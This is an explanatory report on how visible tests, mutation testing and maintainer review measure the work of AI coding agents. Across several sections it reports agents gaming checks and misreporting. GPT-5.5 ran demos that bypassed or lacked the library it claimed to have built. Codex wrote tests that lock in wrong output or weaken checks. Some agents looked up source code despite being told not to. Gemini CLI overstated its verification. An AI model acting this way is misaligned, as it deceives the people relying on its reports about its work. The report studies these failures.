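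Without the tests, the agents got 76% of the behaviours right on average. Each cell had only three runs, but the difference in scores is too large for the small sample to matter much. Excluding the run that scored 161, the worst run with tests beat the best run without them by 32.

In the run that scored 161, GPT-5.5 had access to the tests but never used them. It opened the help page for the test command once, built a library, reviewed it and stopped. The score is what one would expect from an agent without tests, but this is only one run.

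No time limit cut any of the 18 runs short. The agents that couldn't see the tests stopped because they thought they had finished. They had written some tests of their own, but these didn't cover clicking or dragging, and none of the agents tried its table in a browser. In one run, Claude considered a browser test and decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". That run had the best score of the six but still missed 33 behaviours.

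### What the tests told the agents

Agents with tests learned whether their code worked, but they could also learn a lot about the table from the test names. Ma and colleagues hid the tests' code so that agents couldn't reverse-engineer it, but left the names visible. One name is "cell height is 34px (smaller than medium 44px)", and another shows that a third click on a column returns it to ascending order. In one run, before writing any code, Claude planned to match the test names.

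An agent without tests could have found the same facts in the source code, but it would have had to notice each one. The higher scores therefore come from both a list of 222 things to get right and the test results, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Cuadron and Gupta found a similar effect in one of their experiments on chains of programming requests. They always hid the tests for the current request, but ran the experiment with the developers' tests for earlier requests either visible or hidden. The visible tests protected against regressions, but they also revealed names and conventions that the next request would rely on. If a hidden test calls a function by a particular name, an agent that doesn't know the name will fail the test however good its code is.

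Two other differences may have affected the scores in the Microsoft experiment. Agents with tests also received the original's demonstration pages ready to run, although the others could find the code for them in the repository. The agents without tests delivered no demonstration page, so the researchers had to write one for each library before grading it, while an agent with tests could keep adjusting its own page until everything passed.

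### The library that nothing used

Browser tests can't run a library by itself. They need a page with a table on it, so they ran on a demo application the agent had built. The demo was supposed to use the library, but the tests couldn't check that it did.

Ma and colleagues therefore examined the code for selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation to see whether the demo used the library's code or its own for each.

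The researchers confirmed the results by replacing parts of the library, such as the resizing code, with code that does nothing, then rerunning the tests for those parts. If the demo uses the library, some of those tests should fail. In one comparison, a Claude run and a GPT-5.5 run had both passed all 222 tests, including 29 for resizing. Disabling the resizing code in Claude's library made 12 of the 29 resizing tests fail. Disabling it in GPT-5.5's library caused no failures, because the demo contained a separate copy of the code.

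Seven of the 11 runs that used the tests had this problem with at least one of the four features. Across those 11 runs, the demo ignored a feature's library code in 12 cases, and in another eight the feature had no working library code. In the most extreme run, GPT-5.5 put everything in a single 1,758-line file and created no library. It passed 221 tests and reported that it had implemented the component library.

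All six libraries that agents built without seeing the tests were real libraries, though incomplete. A programmer who wanted a library would be better off with the one that passed 148 tests than with the single file that passed 221.

GPT-5.5 had the problem in all five runs in which it used the tests, including two with the warning. Claude had it in two of six, both without the warning. That doesn't show that the warning helped Claude, because if the problem had occurred in two of the six runs at random, both would have been in the group without the warning one time in five.

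Even the four sound libraries that Claude built in runs with tests were less complete as products than the three it built without them. Each of those three included a file for publishing the library and 10 or 11 files of Claude's own tests. None of the six libraries from runs with tests included a publishing file or Claude's own tests.

Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, because the tests were accurate and a correct library would have passed them. They are unsure whether the agents knew what they were doing. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate. But its reports described libraries that the code didn't contain, as if it hadn't noticed they were missing.

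A different harness could probably have prevented the problem. To grade the libraries built without tests, the researchers wrote the demos themselves and connected them to each library. If the harness had supplied such a demo from the start, an agent with no library would have failed. But a person would have had to do the extra work of deciding in advance how other code would call the library. Git's tests have the same limitation with Grit's library.

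### Two benchmarks for whole programs

The table was fairly small, and its source code was available. Two benchmarks from 2026, MirrorCode and ProgramBench, have agents rebuild entire programs without the source code. In both, the agent gets the program's documentation and a working copy that it can run but not read. It has no internet access, and its version must pass every test to count as a solution. The main difference for this question is that MirrorCode lets agents run some of the tests, while ProgramBench hides them all.

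Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is a joint project with METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. It has 25 command-line programs, including small utilities, cryptography tools and interpreters for programming languages. Each has hundreds to thousands of tests, drawn from its own test suite, real data and language models. The agent's version must print exactly what the original prints.

Agents can run the visible tests as often as they like. Epoch AI holds out an average of 34% of the tests, because an agent that saw them all could store the answers in a table and look them up, as the leap-year function did with its special case for 1900. Epoch AI also grades each solution on a separate system without the original program, so a solution can't pass by forwarding its inputs to the original.

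For most programs in its paper, Epoch AI allowed the agents a billion tokens per attempt and set no time limit. One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure.

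In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported a solve rate of 56% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none completed any of the large ones. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *ProgramBench*, which used 200 programs. None of the nine models they tested solved any of them. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Half of the programs have fewer than about 8,600 lines of code, but the set also includes SQLite, FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

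An agent wrote ProgramBench's tests, a median of 770 per program, after studying each program's source code, documentation and existing tests. The researchers removed tests that even a dummy program could pass. On a sample of 100 programs, the remaining tests exercised an average of 80% of the code, compared with 57% for the developers' own suites. The hidden tests still contain some human work, because the agent could adapt tests that developers had already written.

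| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Epoch AI and METR | Meta, Stanford and Harvard |
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can run | About two thirds | None |
| Limits in the original paper | A billion tokens for most programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and six hours |
| Needed to solve a task | Pass every test | Pass every test |
| First result for Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

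### How much of the gap comes from the tests?

The visible tests could plausibly account for much of the difference between 56% and 0%, though not necessarily all of it. Suppose an agent's first version of a program fails ten tests out of a thousand. In MirrorCode, the agent would see about seven of the failures, and fixing those might also fix the other three if they have the same causes. In ProgramBench, the agent wouldn't know that anything was wrong, and a program that passes 99% of its tests counts as a failure.

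This can't be the only reason, because the ProgramBench programs were usually further from finished. Even the best model rarely passed at least 95% of the tests in ProgramBench, while failed attempts in MirrorCode typically passed at least 90%.

Budgets also differed greatly. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench task, while rebuilding gotree cost about 66 times as much. But in 98.1% of the 1,800 ProgramBench runs, the agent submitted its program voluntarily rather than being stopped by a limit, so a higher limit wouldn't have helped in those runs. GPT 5.4 called the model only 16 times per task on average and usually wrote nearly all of its code in one step. In about 40% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it.

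Agents that can see the tests have a reason to keep working while any are failing. Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's lead developer, says in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from before MirrorCode's release, that agents can work for a very long time on a precisely specified task because they "sort of know where they're at". In ProgramBench, an agent would have to judge its progress by comparing its own program with the original.

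A different harness might have made the agents do so. It could, for example, have refused the first submission and told the agent to try more inputs. Yang and colleagues used a very simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, to compare the models fairly. In an interview with Snorkel AI, Yang presented this as a starting point for finding out where a better harness would help. MirrorCode's harness is fairly simple too, but it has a tool for running the visible tests, and it condenses old parts of the conversation so that an agent can keep working past the limit on how much text the model can read at once.

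One MirrorCode author suspected that ProgramBench either failed to elicit the models' full ability or set unfair or impossible tasks. Program size doesn't explain the zero result, since more than half of ProgramBench's programs are smaller than gotree, but it is harder to judge whether the tasks were fair.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks designed to be fairer, points out that the agent that wrote the original tests could read the source code, while the agents being graded could not. The tests might therefore cover behaviour that nobody would think to look for. Yang and colleagues had considered this objection and argued that an agent can discover any expected behaviour by running the same command on the original program. Their audit of all 200 tasks found no tests for undocumented commands or options.

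But a critic has since reported an apparent counterexample in seqtk, a biology program. Its tests use two commands that the critic says are missing from the documentation given to the agents. Another critic found that the documentation supplied for FFmpeg mostly pointed to a website that agents couldn't visit. An agent can learn what any command does by running it, but only if it knows the command exists. Visible tests also help agents find out which commands exist. Epoch AI gives agents example inputs partly to show them how much of the original program they need to rebuild.

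Matching every test is hard for people too. An engineer who tried to rebuild several MirrorCode programs by hand doesn't remember getting a perfect score on any of them. Part of the difficulty was reproducing the originals' bugs.

Comparing the two benchmarks gives much weaker evidence than the Microsoft experiment, even though their programs are more realistic. Measuring the effect of visible tests properly would require running one of the benchmarks twice, once with the tests visible and once with them hidden, using the same models, harness and budget.

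### Newer models did better with the tests still hidden

No model had solved a ProgramBench task in the original paper, but one did less than a week after the paper's date. On 12 May 2026, Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a task at two different settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. By November 2026, the best model on one leaderboard had solved about a fifth of the tasks.

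Agents still couldn't see any of the tests, so at least some programs can be rebuilt exactly without visible tests. A stronger model can get more right the first time, and it may also be better at checking its work against the original program. The leaderboard score alone doesn't show which mattered more.

Scores on MirrorCode's current leaderboard can't be compared with the 56% from June because Epoch AI changed the conditions. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

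Both benchmarks use open-source programs, so the models had probably seen much of the original code in training and may remember some of it even when they can't see the source or the tests. Epoch AI checked for this and found that models solved several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to remember. It concludes that memory wasn't the main reason for the results but can't rule out that it helped.

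Yang and colleagues had agents write in a different programming language from the original's. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did worse, but all three GPT models did slightly better, so the effect of memory isn't clear here either. In another experiment, they gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. Judges flagged between 20% and 36% of the runs by the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code.

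### The original program is still an oracle

Even with the tests hidden, all of these agents could still find out what the correct output was. The agents that rebuilt the table had the original's source code and could run it. In MirrorCode and ProgramBench, an agent can run the original program on any input and see the correct output. It could save thousands of those outputs to use as tests.

An agent that can run the original program can get the right answers from it, but when the tests are hidden, the agent doesn't know which inputs they use. As with the test for 1900, someone has to know which inputs are worth trying. That takes much more knowledge for a program with hundreds of options, and people who have maintained the program for years have a lot of it.

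The agents in ProgramBench did use the original program. Four of the models spent 23% to 34% of their actions running or inspecting it. The Claude models alternated between examining the original and writing code throughout their runs, as someone comparing two programs would. The agents still missed some of the differences between the original and their own versions.

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) also withheld the original software, normally giving agents only a written description of it. In one experiment, the researchers also showed the agents every test used for grading. Scores rose substantially but stayed below 60%.

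Those results are from December 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The researchers attributed the remaining failures to the difficulty of coordinating a large program over a long run.

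## Can agents write the tests themselves?

Nearly all the agents in those experiments were copying a program they could run or read. A team building something new has no original to copy and no existing tests. Unless people write the tests, the agents have to write them from a description of what the program should do.

The number of tests an agent writes is a poor measure of their quality, and so is coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. The weak leap-year suite from the first section has 100% coverage because the function has only one line, but a function that is wrong about 1900 still passes.

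### Grading tests with planted faults

The mutation score is a better guide. To measure it, a tester makes many copies of a correct program and deliberately adds one small fault to each. The score is the share of these copies, called mutants, on which at least one test in the suite fails.

The correct leap-year function returns `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`. Here are five mutants of it, with the tests from the better suite (1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024) that fail on each:

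| Fault | Tests that fail |
| --- | --- |
| `and` becomes `or` | 1900, 2023 |
| `!= 0` becomes `== 0` | 1900, 2024 |
| Only `year % 4 == 0` is left | 1900 |
| The condition about 400 is missing | 2000 |
| 400 becomes 200 | None |

The weak suite, which tests only 2023 and 2024, catches the first two mutants and scores 40%. The better suite scores 80%. Adding a test for 1800 to the better suite would catch the last mutant, because 1800 is divisible by 200 but not by 400.

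Some changes don't introduce a fault. If 400 becomes 16, the function still gives the right answer for every year, because a year divisible by 100 is divisible by 16 only if it is also divisible by 400. No test can catch this mutant, so a tester has to leave it out or accept a score below 100%.

### Suites written from a specification

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, used mutants to measure how well agents can test a program they have never seen. It covered 165 command-line programs from ProgramBench. For each one, an agent had up to six hours to write a complete test suite from a prose specification, typically about 5,600 words long, without access to the program or its code.

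The researchers first ran each suite on the correct program and discarded any test that failed. They then ran the remaining tests on an average of 74 mutants per program, each violating one requirement in the specification. The benchmark's own reference suite catches every mutant, so a perfect score is possible.

In a separate task, the same agents built programs from the same specifications, and the researchers ran the reference tests on those.

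| Model | Mutants caught | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by its programs | Cost per suite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

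Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify". Almost all of Opus 5's tests were correct, but together they missed 44.5% of the mutants.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the numbers support, because the two scores measure different things. A program that passes 93% of a typical reference suite of 679 tests still fails about 50 of them. The mutants are also unusually hard to catch. For 73% of them, exactly one reference test fails, so a suite without that check misses the mutant. Many real faults break several behaviours at once and are easier to notice.

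The suites might also do worse on real faults, because the mutants came from a separate process, whereas an agent's own mistakes may come from a misunderstanding that its tests repeat. So 44.5% is only a rough estimate of the false acceptance rate. If it were right, a pass would raise the chance that a program is correct from 80% to 90%.

### Why the suites missed so much

Some of the suites were too small. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites. Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer, which probably helps explain its higher score. Its tests still missed nearly half of the mutants.

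Agents often tested a feature without trying the combination of inputs that would reveal a fault. For example, ast-grep, a program that searches code for patterns, accepts several files at once, and one mutant ignored every file after the first. Opus 5 caught it because it had written a test with two files, while Sol missed it because it had tested the command with only one.

Other tests ran the right command but checked too little. ast-grep can generate a script for the command shell Elvish, but one mutant generated a script for another shell, Zsh, instead. Opus 5's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned the program's commands, which was also true of the Zsh script.

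Agents might also have left tests out because they weren't sure of the right answers. To check this, the researchers gave Sol the correct program to run along with the specification. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Even though Sol could get the right answer for any input by running the program, it still didn't test the inputs needed to catch more bugs.

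Raising Sol's reasoning setting from low to the highest increased the share of mutants its test suites caught from 31.3% to 46.5%, and increased the cost per suite from $0.45 to $2.40.

Part of the trouble may be that agents stop too early, which Gu, Nashid and Mesbah (2026) call "lazy generation" in *SCATE*. In their example, a user asks Google's Gemini CLI for tests that cover as much as possible of one part of a Java program. The agent reports that it has generated and verified the tests, but when the user asks about coverage, they turn out to run 42% of the lines and 31% of the branches (the possible outcomes of the code's decisions).

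Gu, Nashid and Mesbah built an automatic supervisor that measures coverage after each round, then prompts the agent to continue, gives it an analysis of the untested code, or stops it. This raised line coverage by 32.3% with Gemini CLI and 6.0% with Claude Code. But higher coverage doesn't guarantee better checks, as the Elvish test showed when it ran the faulty code and passed.

### Who wrote the specifications?

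A model wrote the specifications in TestSuiteBench, but it based them on the reference suites, which came from ProgramBench and so drew partly on the developers' own tests. The model first described every tested behaviour in prose. It then had agents write programs and tests from that description, looked for failures the description had caused, and corrected the text. It repeated this until the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failing tests.

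An agent that reads the result learns much of what the developers decided and what they thought worth testing, even though it never sees a human-written test. It also doesn't face the ambiguities that caused problems for earlier agents.

Ordinary documentation was far less useful than the specifications. Egashira and colleagues chose 30 programs with extensive developer documentation, and when they gave Sol that documentation instead of the specifications, its mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because the mutants break requirements that the documentation may never mention, leaving a tester to guess.

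The researchers argue that their specifications are realistic because anyone who wants software built from scratch has to describe it in similar detail. That may be true, but for a new program, somebody has to decide all those details without an existing test suite to take them from.

### Agents that scored higher than people

Agents look much better in another study. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three agents write new ones. The human tests caught 62.5% of the mutants on average, compared with 72.4% for Codex's tests, 77.6% for Cursor's and 81.8% for Claude Code's.

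Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies, so better models can't explain the higher scores. Pasternak and colleagues did run their models with high reasoning effort, but Sol's score was 35 points higher than in TestSuiteBench, and raising its effort to the maximum there added only nine. The tasks themselves were very different:

| | Egashira and colleagues | Pasternak and colleagues |
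| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 165 command-line programs, median 7,008 lines | 240 projects, median 1,688 lines, none over 10,000 |
| What the agents had | A specification in prose | The code, which they could run |
| Mutants | Each breaks one stated requirement | Small automatic edits, such as swapping + and − |
| Compared with | A reference suite that catches every mutant by design | The projects' own human-written tests |
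| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 72.4% |

Access to the code probably matters most. An agent that can read the code can choose inputs that reach each branch. It can then run the code and copy the output into a test without knowing whether the output is right. Such a test is useful as a regression test because it will catch later changes, but it can't reveal a mistake already in the code.

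In one run, Codex was testing a geometry library and noticed that the library calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². It then wrote a test that requires an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, although the correct area is 4π. Its instructions required every test to pass and didn't allow it to change the library, but it could have left that test out. The researchers found this or a related failure, such as weakening a test until it no longer checked the intended behaviour, in 75 of 675 Codex runs.

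The human suites weren't written to maximize the score either. Developers write tests alongside their other work, and these were fairly small open-source projects. Pasternak and colleagues note that companies often have more mature suites. The agents' lead also shrank as projects grew. In projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, the human tests caught 56.6% of the mutants, Codex caught 54.6%, and Claude Code still caught 75.2%. Git and SQLite are much larger than any project in the sample.

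Claude Code got some of its lead by writing more tests. On projects of up to 1,000 lines, it wrote an average of 152 tests, while people wrote 37. But Codex wrote only 32 for the same projects, and its tests caught 83.7% of the mutants, compared with 67.4% for the human-written tests, so the number of tests can't be the whole explanation.

The study supports using agents to write regression tests for small projects that already work. TestSuiteBench is more relevant to new programs, whose code may be wrong.

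### Do agents benefit from their own tests?

Even weak tests might help an agent while it works. Chen and colleagues looked for this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new tests for 83% of the issues and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for 0.6% and solved 71.8%.

The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also tested the same model with different instructions. When they told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it still solved 359 issues but produced 20% more output. They told two other models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, not to write new tests. Kimi K2 solved 304 issues instead of 317 and read about half as many tokens, while DeepSeek solved 291 instead of 300 and read a third fewer tokens.

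The changes in how much the models read and wrote were statistically significant, but the changes in the number of issues they solved weren't. Together, the two models that stopped writing tests lost 22 of their 617 solved issues, which could be due to chance or to losing a small benefit from the tests.

Many of these tests didn't really test the code. For every model that wrote tests regularly, they contained more lines that printed a value than lines that checked one. Printing is a reasonable way to find out what a program does, but it won't make a test fail if the program later breaks. The projects also came with human-written tests, so new ones may have had less to add. New programs don't have existing tests, so the result may not apply to them.

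The tests that agents add to real projects vary a lot in how strictly they check the code. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents. In 80.2% of them, the added lines contained no explicit check or only a weak one, such as checking that a result exists. This figure overstates the problem, because a change can improve an existing test file without adding a check. The share of new test files with a strong check ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. A check that compares a result with an expected value counts as strong even if that value is wrong.

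*Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture, based on ten TypeScript projects. Agents made 16.4% of the 2,232 commits that added tests. Their tests typically contained two assertions, while human tests contained one. In the three projects where the researchers could measure coverage, agents' tests contributed about as much to it as people's did.

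Both studies use the same collection of agents' contributions. But Yoshimoto and colleagues chose the projects where agents had added the most tests, and they counted assertions only in tests that remained in the latest release, by which time developers may already have deleted many of the bad ones. Banik and colleagues' data end in July 2025, so newer agents may behave differently.

### When the code and the tests share a mistake

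Suppose an agent misreads 10% of the requirements when it writes a program, and someone else then writes tests from the same requirements. If the tester shares 5% of the agent's misreadings, 0.5% of the requirements end up wrong in both the code and the tests. If the tester shares 80% of them, the figure is 8%.

In a program with 100 such requirements, the chance that no shared misreading gets through is about 61% with the first tester and 0.02% with the second. Adding more tests doesn't help, because if the tester has misread a requirement, every test of it will check for the wrong answer.

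In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much an agent's own faulty code weakens the tests it writes. They had five models write programs for short exercises and, for each exercise, kept the faulty program whose fault was hardest to detect. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty program or in a new one that contained only the task description. Tests written in the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new one.

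Neither the number of tests nor their coverage explained the difference, and telling the models to reason step by step didn't remove it. Models shown the task description along with the faulty code did little better than models shown only the code, so they seem to have relied mostly on the code once they could see it.

Starting a new conversation takes almost no effort, but tests written that way still missed 75% of the faults. If those rates applied to the requirements above, 7.5% would get through, compared with 8.6% for tests written in the same conversation. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because Konstantinou and colleagues selected difficult faults and used fairly weak models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

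People share mistakes too. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote the same program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. So a human tester doesn't guarantee the 5% in the example.

### One test for each rule

Agents write better tests when somebody tells them the rules the code must follow. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had models write small Python functions from short requests that left out some of those rules. In the main experiment, 30 of the 48 functions were wrong. A second model then wrote tests either from the same request, with an instruction to try invalid inputs and unusual cases, or from a list of rules, with one test for each rule. It wrote the same number of tests either way.

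Tests based on the request caught 18 of the 30 wrong functions, while tests based on the rules caught all 30. On three other tasks, tests written without the rules rejected correct code in 33% of checks, and tests written from the rules never did. For example, the correct function for turning numbers into spreadsheet column names returns empty text for 0, but every set of tests written without the rules required an error.

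The content of the rules mattered much more than the list format. The tester caught 27 of the 30 when it got the rules as an ordinary paragraph, but two when it had to plan its own list of cases without the rules.

This result is less surprising given that the tester had the rules and the model that wrote the functions didn't. The experiment is good evidence for writing rules down, but it doesn't show that a tester can avoid a misreading when it has the same text as the model writing the code.

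People still have to decide what the rules are. Haeri and Ghelichi wrote the rules for their main tasks themselves. When they removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught only six of the 30 wrong functions. All the remaining tests were still correct, so a user would have seen no sign that anything was missing. When a model derived the rules from the request, it recovered only part of the benefit because it missed rules that the request didn't state.

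A tester can also pick the wrong example for a correct rule. One rule required a size of at least 1. The test used 0, which the faulty function rejected, and so missed that the function accepted −1. A large program offers many more chances to make this mistake. The agents in TestSuiteBench were given every requirement and still missed between 44% and 81% of the mutants. They did not have to write a test for each requirement. Making them do so would probably have helped Sol, whose suites were small.

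### A different model as the tester

A second model should reduce shared mistakes, but the evidence so far suggests the gain is modest. Egashira and colleagues combined the test suites from Opus 5, Sol and Gemini, which together caught 59% of all the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus 5 alone. The 54% is slightly below Opus 5's 55.5% because programs with more mutants count for more here.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents. They collected 48 versions of the same missile-defence program, written by different agents and models in different programming languages, and ran them all on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 115.

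Ron and colleagues then let groups of three versions vote on each answer. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three on 131. That is a useful improvement, but if the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on fewer than one input in a million. The researchers trace many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous.

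These were programs rather than tests, but a team could use a second program for differential testing. When the two programs' outputs differ, a person may have to decide which is right. If the specification is ambiguous, the person also has to decide what it should specify. When both programs are wrong in the same way, the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

### Using mutants as feedback

An agent can also make its own mutants, see which ones its tests miss, and write tests to catch them. In the leap-year example, it would add a test for a year like 1800 to catch the mutant with 200 in place of 400. Opus 5 tried to make mutants for 33 of the 165 programs in TestSuiteBench without being told to, more often than the other models whose runs the researchers analysed. It also had the best score, but the mutants may not be the reason, since Sol made none and still scored higher than DeepSeek.

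Mutation testing works well for code that is already correct, but it can't reveal a rule that the code leaves out. Suppose an agent writes a leap-year function as `year % 4 == 0` and tests it on 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. If a mutant replaces the 4 with any other positive whole number, at least one of these tests will fail. The suite looks thorough, but the function still wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. No mutant reveals the missing rule about centuries, because the function has no code for that rule that a mutant could change.

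The expected answer for each new test has to come from a person or from a specification that a person has approved. Someone may also have to recognise harmless mutants, like the one with 16, so the agent doesn't keep looking for a test that can't exist.

### Properties and proofs

In property-based testing, the tester writes down something that should be true for every input, and a computer checks it on many random inputs. For example, any 400 years in a row should contain exactly 97 leap years. The function `year % 4 == 0` gives 100 whatever the starting year, so it fails, and it would still fail with a special case for 1900. The tester doesn't have to think of 1900 to catch the error, but someone has to know that the correct number is 97.

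Haeri and Ghelichi had a model choose its own properties from the short requests. These properties caught 28 of the 30 wrong functions, nearly as many as the tests based on rules. However, two of the model's 15 sets of properties rejected a correct function for reading Roman numerals, because they required "IIII" to cause an error. The task's rules forbade only invalid characters and accepted "IIII" as 4. Many people would also reject "IIII", since 4 is usually written "IV". The people who want the program have to decide whether it should accept both, and testing with random inputs can't settle that.

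Formal proof goes further because it covers every input. Someone states in a formal language what a function must return, and an agent can write both the code and a proof that the code always returns it. Nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof.

The formal statement can still be wrong. If an agent misreads 10% of the requirements and repeats the mistake in the formal statement 80% of the time, it implements 8% of the requirements incorrectly but with valid proofs. For example, an agent that overlooks the rule about centuries could state that a year is a leap year exactly when it is divisible by 4, and then prove that `year % 4 == 0` meets this statement for every year. To catch the mistake, a person has to compare the formal statement with what they wanted.

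## What does passing every test leave undone?

A valid proof or a full set of passing tests covers only what somebody wrote down. People also want code that others can read and change, documentation that matches it, and a lot of behaviour they never thought to mention. Grit's makers warned that it might corrupt users' files despite its test results, and one agent in Ma and colleagues' experiment passed nearly every test without building the required library. Several groups have measured how much work remains after the tests pass, some by asking people to review the code and others by trying out whole products as a user would.

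### Eighteen issues, none ready to merge

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared two ways of grading the same work. The researchers took 18 issues from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' developers had already resolved each issue, in 1.3 hours on average, and written tests for the result. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the same issues without seeing those tests.

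The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts. The researchers also reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues by hand to judge whether the project could merge it into its main code without much further work. None of the 15 was ready, including the four that had passed every test.

All four attempts that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and two were hard to read or maintain. One didn't do what the issue asked. Apart from that last fault, the 11 attempts that failed the tests had the same problems about as often, so whether an attempt passed was little guide to the quality of the rest of the work.

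None of the four passing attempts was ready to merge, but METR estimated that a person would need only 26 minutes on average to repair one, about a third of the time the original developers took. Four is also a tiny sample. If half of all passing attempts were ready to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time.

The two projects also have hundreds of contributors and unusually high standards, and the reviewers weren't the developers who normally decide what to merge. No human submissions went through the same checklist, so nobody knows how many would have failed it.

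### What maintainers would accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) dealt with several of these weaknesses. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and each reviewed patches for their own project. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches people had written.

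The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Some of their decisions must therefore have been a matter of taste, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even with this correction, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score on average. The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

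The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed as the models improved. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the maintainers also found more that passed without properly resolving the issue. With Claude Opus 4, poor code quality was the only problem in many patches that would previously have failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

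It isn't clear whether the gap between the two scores was growing. Across all five models, acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is now more than a year old. Later models may well do better, especially since agents can fix code quality problems when someone points them out. METR gave the agents one attempt and no feedback, and doesn't claim that they couldn't satisfy a maintainer.

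### When the tests are wrong

Some failures are the fault of the tests. In 2024, experts reviewed 1,699 problems from SWE-bench to remove those with bad tests or unclear descriptions, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 of these problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

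They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of the code, so they rejected many solutions that worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One of the overly strict tests was for pylint, a program that checks Python code. The test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer happened to create as part of the fix. That name isn't in the description, so a fix without it fails before any test has run. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy has the other kind of fault. SymPy's developers had fixed three bugs in one function at once and tested all three, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug and failed on the other two.

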